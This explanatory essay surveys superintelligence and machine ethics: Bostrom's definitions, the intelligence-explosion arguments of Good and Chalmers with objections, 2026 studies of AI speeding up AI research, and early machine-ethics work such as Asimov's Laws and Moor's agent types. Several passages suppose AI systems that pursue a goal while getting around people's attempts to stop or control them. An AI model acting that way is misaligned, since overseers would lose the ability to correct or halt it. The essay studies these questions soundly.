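# Superintelligence and Machine Ethics: How Philosophers Frame the Long-Run Future of AI, and What Experts Expect

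## What superintelligence and machine ethics mean, and how arguments about them differ from fiction

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence far above the human level, and machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically. Both subjects concern what a machine will do when no person is controlling it. Novelists and film-makers explored this question before philosophers did, and philosophers took it up long before anyone could answer it by testing a real machine. Part of the philosophers' work has therefore always been to show that their arguments about thinking machines differ from fiction.

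### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines superintelligence as any intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. This is the usual definition, and Fitch starts an interview with Bostrom from it in *Letter from Utopia*. Wikipedia gives the chess program Fritz as an example that falls short of "virtually all", because it beats people only at chess. The definition leaves open whether the intellect has a body, feelings or any wish to harm anyone.

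Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasize the word "general". The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not play checkers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, whereas a person can learn to do both by watching them.

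Beyond that, definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people, giving a score from 0 to 100%. The systems of 2024 and 2025 scored unevenly, with strong results on knowledge and very weak ones on storing long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that those systems did not meet the definition, however good they were at particular tasks, because it requires parity with humans across all the abilities tested. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A predicted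 date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

Machine ethics is easier to define. In *Machine Ethics*, a volume they edited, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for people who use machines. A person who steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner is responsible for where it goes, but a Roomba steers itself, so its safeguards have to be in the design. Even the designers of a cash machine must make it hard for money to reach the wrong person, limit the damage when it does, and protect the customer's privacy. Designers can't foresee everything a care robot might do, as they can with a cash machine. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a robot asks a woman to show her empty pillbox and lectures her about her medication while a relative watches over the internet, with no hint that she knows the relative is watching.

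An artificial moral agent is a machine designed with some way of choosing ethically acceptable actions. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) called the autonomous software of their day "ethically blind" because it made decisions without explicit moral reasoning. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* gives the example of a care system that detects that somebody has not moved for a while and must decide whether to alert the family, and after how long. The machine needs some rule for weighing privacy and autonomy against health. Calling it an agent does not imply that it is conscious or that anyone could blame it.

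What a machine "wants" can be either a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps to reach another. For almost everyone, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal, done to avoid trouble with the authorities that would get in the way of things they care about. Bostrom (2012) gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he also deliberately defines "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Readers who take the word to imply wisdom will misread much of this literature, because in Bostrom's sense an agent whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be extremely intelligent.

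In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. The dispute is over the second part, since extinction counts under either view. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that Bostrom treats a failure to reach technological maturity as a loss of this kind, which puts a fair and sustainable future without much new technology in the same class as nuclear war.

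### Expected utility

Much of the reasoning in this field, about machines and about risks, uses one piece of mathematics. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o is each possible outcome, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person does A, and U(o) is a number for how strongly the person prefers o. Under the theory, the person should choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this rule with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

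| Act | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose the walker minds the rain less, so that the outcomes are worth 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (free). The order of preference has not changed, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the numbers affect the decision, so somebody has to justify them.

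Expected utility theory enters the superintelligence debate in two places. First, theorists often model an advanced AI as an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected utility, where "utility" is the value its final goals assign to an outcome and need not involve pleasure or self-interest. Second, people who rank risks multiply small probabilities by enormous losses. To take invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, which would outrank many certain harms. Grba objects that this multiplication is hard to do rigorously with so little information about the probabilities, and that it relies on an unstated idea of what is valuable. The objection is fair, and decision theorists know a version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected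 utility is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but faces four major challenges: unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Unbounded value and imprecise probabilities apply to existential risk almost by definition.

### The robot and the broom

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet, a malevolent superintelligence, sends killer robots to hunt people down. Yudkowsky told a 2016 conference at New York University that AI run amok would probably look less like the Terminator and more like the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* (Conn, 2016, *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*). Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, brings the broom to life to do a chore. The broom bears him no ill will, but it keeps to its one goal whatever he does, multiplies, and becomes more efficient. A sorcerer eventually stops it in the film,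 but there would be no sorcerer to stop an AI. Bostrom's imagined paperclip-making machine also pursues a single goal without ill will.

The obvious retort is that the broom comes out of a film too. It does, and nobody's estimate of anything should move because a cartoon broom caused a flood. But the broom is only a picture of an argument, and the argument survives without it. Written out, it needs something like these premises:

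1. People will build a machine that can pursue a goal effectively across many situations.
2. The goal they give it will leave out something they care about.
3. The machine will be capable enough to get around their attempts to stop it.
4. Nobody will be able to repair the damage afterwards.

A sceptic can deny any one of these premises and accept the rest. At the same conference Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, disputed the first. He said that such advanced AI was a very long way off, and that researchers could make the icing and the cherry but had no idea how to make the cake. A reader can also give each premise a probability, assuming the ones before it are true. If each gets 0.8, the whole argument gets about 0.41, and if each gets 0.3, it gets less than one percent. These figures are only illustrations, but assigning probabilities lets two people find out which premises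 they disagree about, which is hard to do in an argument about Skynet.

A fictional AI like Skynet also needs motives that an audience will recognise. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive, though attractiveness depends on the observer's mind. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might feel hunger or fear injury as we do, but an artificial mind need not care about either.

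Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, reports that nearly all careful accounts reject the robot uprising and place the danger in indifference, while critics keep attacking film plots, sometimes attributing them to writers who had explicitly rejected them. Eden's think tank, the Sapience Project, was defending the legitimacy of the debate, so he had an interest in finding its critics confused. He is right on the main point, at least about Bostrom, whose hypothetical sand-counting agent has no hostility toward anyone.

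### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky named the underlying mistake in a 2003 talk. The entry *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that people treat a film such as *The Terminator* as a case from history, as though its events had happened on another planet. He grants that hardly anyone believes such films, and that people who saw *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on the date of its nuclear war. Yudkowsky once made the mistake himself. Someone argued that computer implants would not raise intelligence much, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had them and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his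 hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

Part of the trouble is that a storyteller cannot say "I don't know". The essay includes a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien spacecraft, is armed with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%). A whole novel written this way would be unreadable. A plot has to follow one possible future, and each detail that makes that future more vivid also makes it less probable.

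People also take their questions about AI from films. Yudkowsky argues that someone who begins by asking whether machines will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a 100-bit proposition while lacking 98 bits of evidence for it. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would narrow roughly 3 × 10^29 possibilities to one. The numbers are rhetorical, but nearly all the work in forecasting is finding the few possibilities that deserve attention, and scriptwriters choose their scenarios for reasons other than forecasting.

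Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for people's tendency to find a scenario plausible because they have seen it in films, which need conflict. Humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning might be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. The bias does not favour pessimists in particular, since good outcomes also make poor films. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a plot device, because Asimov would have had no stories if the laws had worked. They think the question "Will AIs be good or evil?" sounds like a search for a film premise, and that the right reply is to ask which AI design the speaker has in mind.

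How much films actually distort people's estimates is another matter. Yudkowsky's essay rests mostly on anecdotes, and he did not measure the effect.

### The same charge in reverse

Other critics think the superintelligence literature is itself fiction in academic form. In *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, Wilks (2017) described Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a stimulating essay on economics and decision theory that relied on an unsubstantiated hypothesis that "belongs more to science fiction than AI". In a later lecture, Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate the revival of the idea. Grba is harsher, seeing a "veneer of scientific rigor" over business interests. He argues that in most of these narratives one can replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" and lose nothing. He also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell,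 who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence, such speculations would remain science fiction and could not be a basis for policy.

The point about motives carries little weight, since the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the theme back to the golems of the Talmud and then lays out the book's case in four parts, starting with the claim that machine intelligence is feasible. Readers can dispute that claim whatever they think of the golem stories. Grba makes a stronger objection when he argues that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do without explaining how one would come about. His objection that no program would make domination its ultimate purpose is less convincing, because in Bostrom's account the final goal can be anything, and the machine seeks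 whatever helps to reach it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made the best-known version of the charge. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into numbered premises and shows that it depends on two claims. The first is that the arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable. The second is that they contradict themselves by imagining an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. But in Bostrom's narrow sense, "intelligence" means skill at finding means, so a highly intelligent AI could still pursue a badly chosen end, just as the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is competent at its chore. This resolves the apparent contradiction but doesn't answer the objection that nobody could test the claims.

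Sceptics' arguments seldom get this treatment, partly because sceptics seldom set them out in scholarly work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that systematically develops the case against existential risk, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one exception. The 2025 paper therefore had to draw its arguments from popular media.

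To answer the charge of fiction, a defender first needs terms that, unlike "magic", exclude something. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes the chess program Fritz, and a system can get a low AGI score. The defender also has to state the premises separately, so that a critic can reject one without having to accept or reject the whole scenario. The hardest requirement is that the premises have observable consequences. If capable machines tend to get around attempts to stop them, systems well short of superintelligence ought to show some sign of it. A tester can give one a task, try to interrupt it and record what happens. If such tests kept coming back negative as systems grew more capable, the premise would lose support. Grba is right that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, with no precedents for calibrating a forecast. That limits what anyone can know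 about the final outcome, but the separate premises can still be investigated.

By autumn 2026, news reports were using the phrase "science fiction" to describe how people used to see the risks of AI. On October 8 the Associated Press reported on a new opinion poll, in a story Fortune carried as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Its reporters described the risk that powerful models could evade human control and hurt humanity as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now "a more pressing concern". About eight in ten of the adults polled thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver they interviewed, still explained the worry through "Terminator", where the robots came back and killed everybody, saying "people relate to that."

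## The intelligence explosion argument since 1965

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, turned the old idea of runaway machine intelligence into an argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

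Writers usually quote the passage only as far as its claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good's sentence then adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes this to mean that Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves. Relying on the machine for this is circular, because people would need some control over it before they could trust its advice about control. Barrat notes that most retellings also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good argues for building the machine early because human survival depends on it. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

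In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Builders could then scale it up at great expense to that of a baby, and for a little more to that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not before the century ended. Both dates passed without it happening, which counts against Good as a forecaster but does not refute his conditional argument. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it, and that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement.

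In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) popularised the name "singularity" for the moment when machines or enhanced humans pass human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

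### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument the form that most philosophers now discuss. (He quoted Good's passage too, and left out the docility condition.) Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Barring what Chalmers calls defeaters, the argument then runs:

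1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on sudden change. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to manage it faster. Some philosophers object that an emulated brain would lack real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it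 was conscious.

The second premise depends on people reaching human-level AI through what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter brain. Machine learning looks much more extendible, and it is the method behind today's leading systems.

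The third premise carries most of the weight. It needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose G measures the relevant ability, and the first machine to beat its designers beats them by a ratio δ. If the thesis holds, every later generation improves on its predecessor by at least the same ratio:

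G(n) ≥ δⁿ × G(0)

With δ = 1.1, a 10% gain each time, machines are a hundred times better than their human designers after 49 generations. Chalmers also describes how this could fail if the gains shrink, from 10% to 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded over infinitely many generations, these gains produce a total improvement of about 21%. Good's reasoning applies equally to both series, because in both every machine designs a better one.

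Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations, say a hundred, and only for some type of system that people can build. The capacity could be programming ability rather than general intelligence, provided that better programmers can write still better programmers. But someone would then have to show that gains in programming bring gains in the things people care about, such as science or the ability to wage war, and Chalmers treats that correlation as an open question.

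A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have. Chalmers lists disasters, resource shortages, a lack of desire to build the next machine, and active prevention. He does not count every obstacle as a defeater, because doing so would make the conclusion trivially true. Dwindling returns to intelligence would therefore falsify the argument, but a government ban on the research would not, since it is a form of active prevention.

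### Speed against difficulty

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step but doesn't cover how long each one takes. To address timing, Chalmers quotes a calculation Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AI systems do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, as Chalmers says, though perhaps not before machines had far surpassed people.

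The calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling is instead twice as hard as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, so every generation takes two years and growth is merely exponential. In general, if designers get s times faster with each generation and the work gets h times harder, each generation takes h/s times as long as the one before. The table keeps s at 2 and varies h.

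| Each step harder by a factor of | Years per generation | Years for ten doublings | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no harder) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4.0 | infinite within 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | 7.5 | infinite within 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 | exponential |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | 227 | slower than exponential |

A thousandfold improvement takes four years in the top row and more than two centuries in the bottom row, and the rows differ only in how fast the problem gets harder. A person can therefore accept everything Good wrote and still expect nothing dramatic. Most of the serious disagreement since 2010 is about this ratio, even where writers describe it differently.

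### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he attacks the growth assumptions. Doubling intelligence every two years would already be very fast, and he points out that most proponents have argued for even faster growth. Bostrom's 2014 book models the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in step with the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the population growth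 of its day and reached an infinite population by 2026.

He thinks claims like this start out improbable and need very good evidence, and he has several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.
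- One bottleneck is enough. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't touch the remaining tenth, the whole gets only ten times faster. Mines, factories and power stations won't become thousands of times more efficient overnight.
- Physical limits close in. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Faster hardware does not bring equal gains in intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

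Thorstad also disputes the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers's main example is Turing, whose design ability differed only a little from an average person's and yet led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example shows little about intelligence as such.

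No good reply to this last criticism is obvious, and the proportionality thesis had almost no evidence behind it in 2010.

Thorstad's other objections have better answers. Exponential growth is enough for Chalmers because he allows decades for the explosion, and doubling every two years gives a thousandfold gain in twenty years. The gains in chess and Go look linear partly because Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that one can rescale any measure of intelligence until the explosion disappears, but rescaling can also make linear growth look explosive.

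Thorstad's chip figures can also support either side of the argument. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. By the table's logic, machine researchers would more than make up for this increase if their output rose by more than 14% with each doubling. Thorstad doubts that better hardware would raise their output that much, and factories would still take time to build. But diminishing returns alone do not rule out explosive growth, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of it already include them.

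### When feedback sustains itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this contest into a threshold, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. His model covers the whole research system, including the people in it. The key quantity is:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if R is below 1, its effects die away. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the table's invented figures would give R values of about 1.7 in the second row, 1 in the third and 0.6 in the last.

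In the basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and R can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the loop can grow. If R is 2 and an improvement takes a year to feed into a successor system, its effect can at most double each year, however much research the laboratory does. If the problem keeps getting harder, R eventually falls below 1 again and the explosion ends.

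Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither would take off alone, but together they reach 1.1. These numbers are illustrative, and Burtsev does not estimate the real ones. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate relies on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

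### Can AI do AI research?

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI ran one such experiment, testing whether a model could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Because the test used a single target technique, it is better evidence of whether AI can replace researchers today than of how soon it might.

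Agents do much better when a computer can check the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks contain only narrow tasks of that sort. Its two case studies of open-ended research gave early evidence that agents can't yet do it.

Systems that modify themselves show a similar pattern. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement on a Chinese technology site, counts a change as self-improvement only if the system carries it into the next round. One system, ELITE, raised its score on a software-engineering benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6% by rewriting the tools and procedures around its model without changing the model itself. In another experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems, and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or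 damaged themselves. In one study, checking the changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost, which is the sort of bottleneck Thorstad had in mind.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that such results will combine into a self-sustaining process. He compares them to the chemistry of life, where researchers can make many of the components of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what gradient could lead from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity. That is a good question about full autonomy, but Burtsev's loop doesn't need full autonomy and can cross the threshold while people still choose the problems.

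The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from a study of Anthropic published in November 2026 by METR, an independent research organisation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) adds that doubling overall progress takes far more than twice the research work, because AI assistance does not itself supply more chips. For instance, if progress rose with the square root of research work, doubling progress would take four times the work.

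This is more consistent with the 15% result than it may seem. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. The *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published on November 30 describes roughly that division of labour. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Nobody has published an estimate of R over several development cycles, and the pace could double with R on either side of the threshold.

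### Whether anyone would hold back

Chalmers expected that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be people's motivations. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent the research, because if it did, a foreign power would get there first.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes up that reasoning in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026). He now regards self-improvement as a real possibility, having watched the subject move from futurism to company strategy within a few years. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, but the AI then found ways to improve it. Conitzer does not take this as proof that AI can build a better successor. He worries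 more that researchers don't agree on what success would look like. Some imagine a stronger version of today's software, others machines that run factories, and others an intelligence whose concepts people could not understand at all.

He models the decision as a game between two players. Starting the process is worth 1 to the player who starts it and does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, starting one changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. At r = ¾, each player gains by starting, but if both start, each ends up with −½ instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = 1½, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player.

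The result changes if one process is as dangerous as two. At r = 1½, both players still do best if neither starts, but once one has started, the other may as well start too. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting some too, though both would be better off if neither did. He thinks the players should be able to coordinate on not starting, but also that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to know what r is.

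## Machine ethics becomes a field, 2000 to 2009

I. J. Good's argument depended on a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. The people who first tried to build good behaviour into machines were thinking of more ordinary ones, such as care robots, driverless cars and hospital software. When they described their work, others often told them that the novelist Isaac Asimov had already done it.

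### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov gave the robots in his stories three rules, in order of priority:

1. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, uses a scene from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" to show how the Laws can conflict. Bullies order a robot called Andrew, who is on his way to the library, to take himself apart. The Third Law requires Andrew to protect himself, but the Second, which takes priority, requires him to obey. He can't fight back either, because he might hurt the bullies and break the First Law. He survives only because a human friend turns up.

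The order of priority settles the conflict, as Asimov intended, but the result is still terrible. Anderson thinks the Laws are a bad basis for machine ethics whether or not robots have moral standing, meaning that their interests count. If a robot like Andrew has moral standing, the Laws make it a slave. If it doesn't, Anderson uses Kant's argument about animals, that people who are cruel to a dog become harsher towards other people. Laws that let people abuse humanlike machines would therefore be bad for people too. This argument gets weaker the less a machine resembles a person, so it barely applies to hospital software.

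An engineer has more reason to worry about what the Laws would make robots do. James Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm. A robot assistant might also have to block many of its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. The First Law can also conflict with itself. Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, in their part of Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), imagine a robot minding a small child who is about to run in front of a speeding car. The robot ought to push the child over, but the First Law forbids this because it will hurt the child, and also forbids doing nothing.

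### How the field formed

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two critics of the field, trace the phrase "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. The research got going with "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and J. Zinser published in 2000. Allen later told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that he was not an ethicist. He had worked mostly on animal minds and taken some postgraduate courses in artificial intelligence, so he took his ideas for the article to Varner, who was an ethicist. Allen's technical question was whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

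The three also proposed a way to judge the results. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. In their "comparative moral Turing test", a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of what a person did in a morally significant situation and one of what a machine did. The machine passes unless the judge picks it as the less moral one significantly more often than the person. The test doesn't require anyone to define morality first. The standard is low, as the three acknowledged, because people often behave badly. The Andersons later suggested comparing machines with trained ethicists.

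In autumn 2005 the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, held what Anderson and Anderson, in *Robot Be Good*, count as the first international symposium on machine ethics. The journal IEEE Intelligent Systems published a special issue on the subject in 2006, and Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out in 2009. Poulsen and colleagues credit it with coining the term "artificial moral agent", but the term already appears in the title of the 2000 article.

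### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines by how much of the ethics goes on inside them.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar also qualify, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

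An *implicit ethical agent* has precautions built into its design. Examples are a cash machine and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots of another plane on a collision course. The designer had an ethical principle in mind, but neither machine contains one.

An *explicit ethical agent* has its own general principles, applies them to different situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and deciding whom to help first.

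A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor wanted researchers to try to build explicit ethical agents, not full ones. Moor answered the objection that ethics requires consciousness by pointing out that chess programs play well without being conscious. The comparison is imperfect because everybody agrees on who has won a chess game, while people often disagree about whether a decision was ethical. To get around this, Moor proposed asking a machine to justify its decisions and judging whether its justifications were as good as a competent person's. Moor thought the most serious obstacle was that computers lacked common-sense knowledge.

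Writers still use the classification, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it as a tool for regulation under the European Union's AI Act. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan treat a plain kettle that can burn someone as an ethical-impact agent and a kettle with a circuit-breaker as an implicit ethical agent, but they admit that the line between implicit and explicit agents can be unclear.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

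In a top-down design, programmers start from an ethical theory and build it into the machine. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a very simple example, JEREMY, which does what Jeremy Bentham called moral arithmetic. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2 and marks it as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone, and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose that telling a secret is very likely to delight one friend (2) and somewhat likely to annoy two others a little (−1 each). The total is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × (1 × 0.5) = 0.6, so if staying silent scores 0, JEREMY recommends telling the secret.

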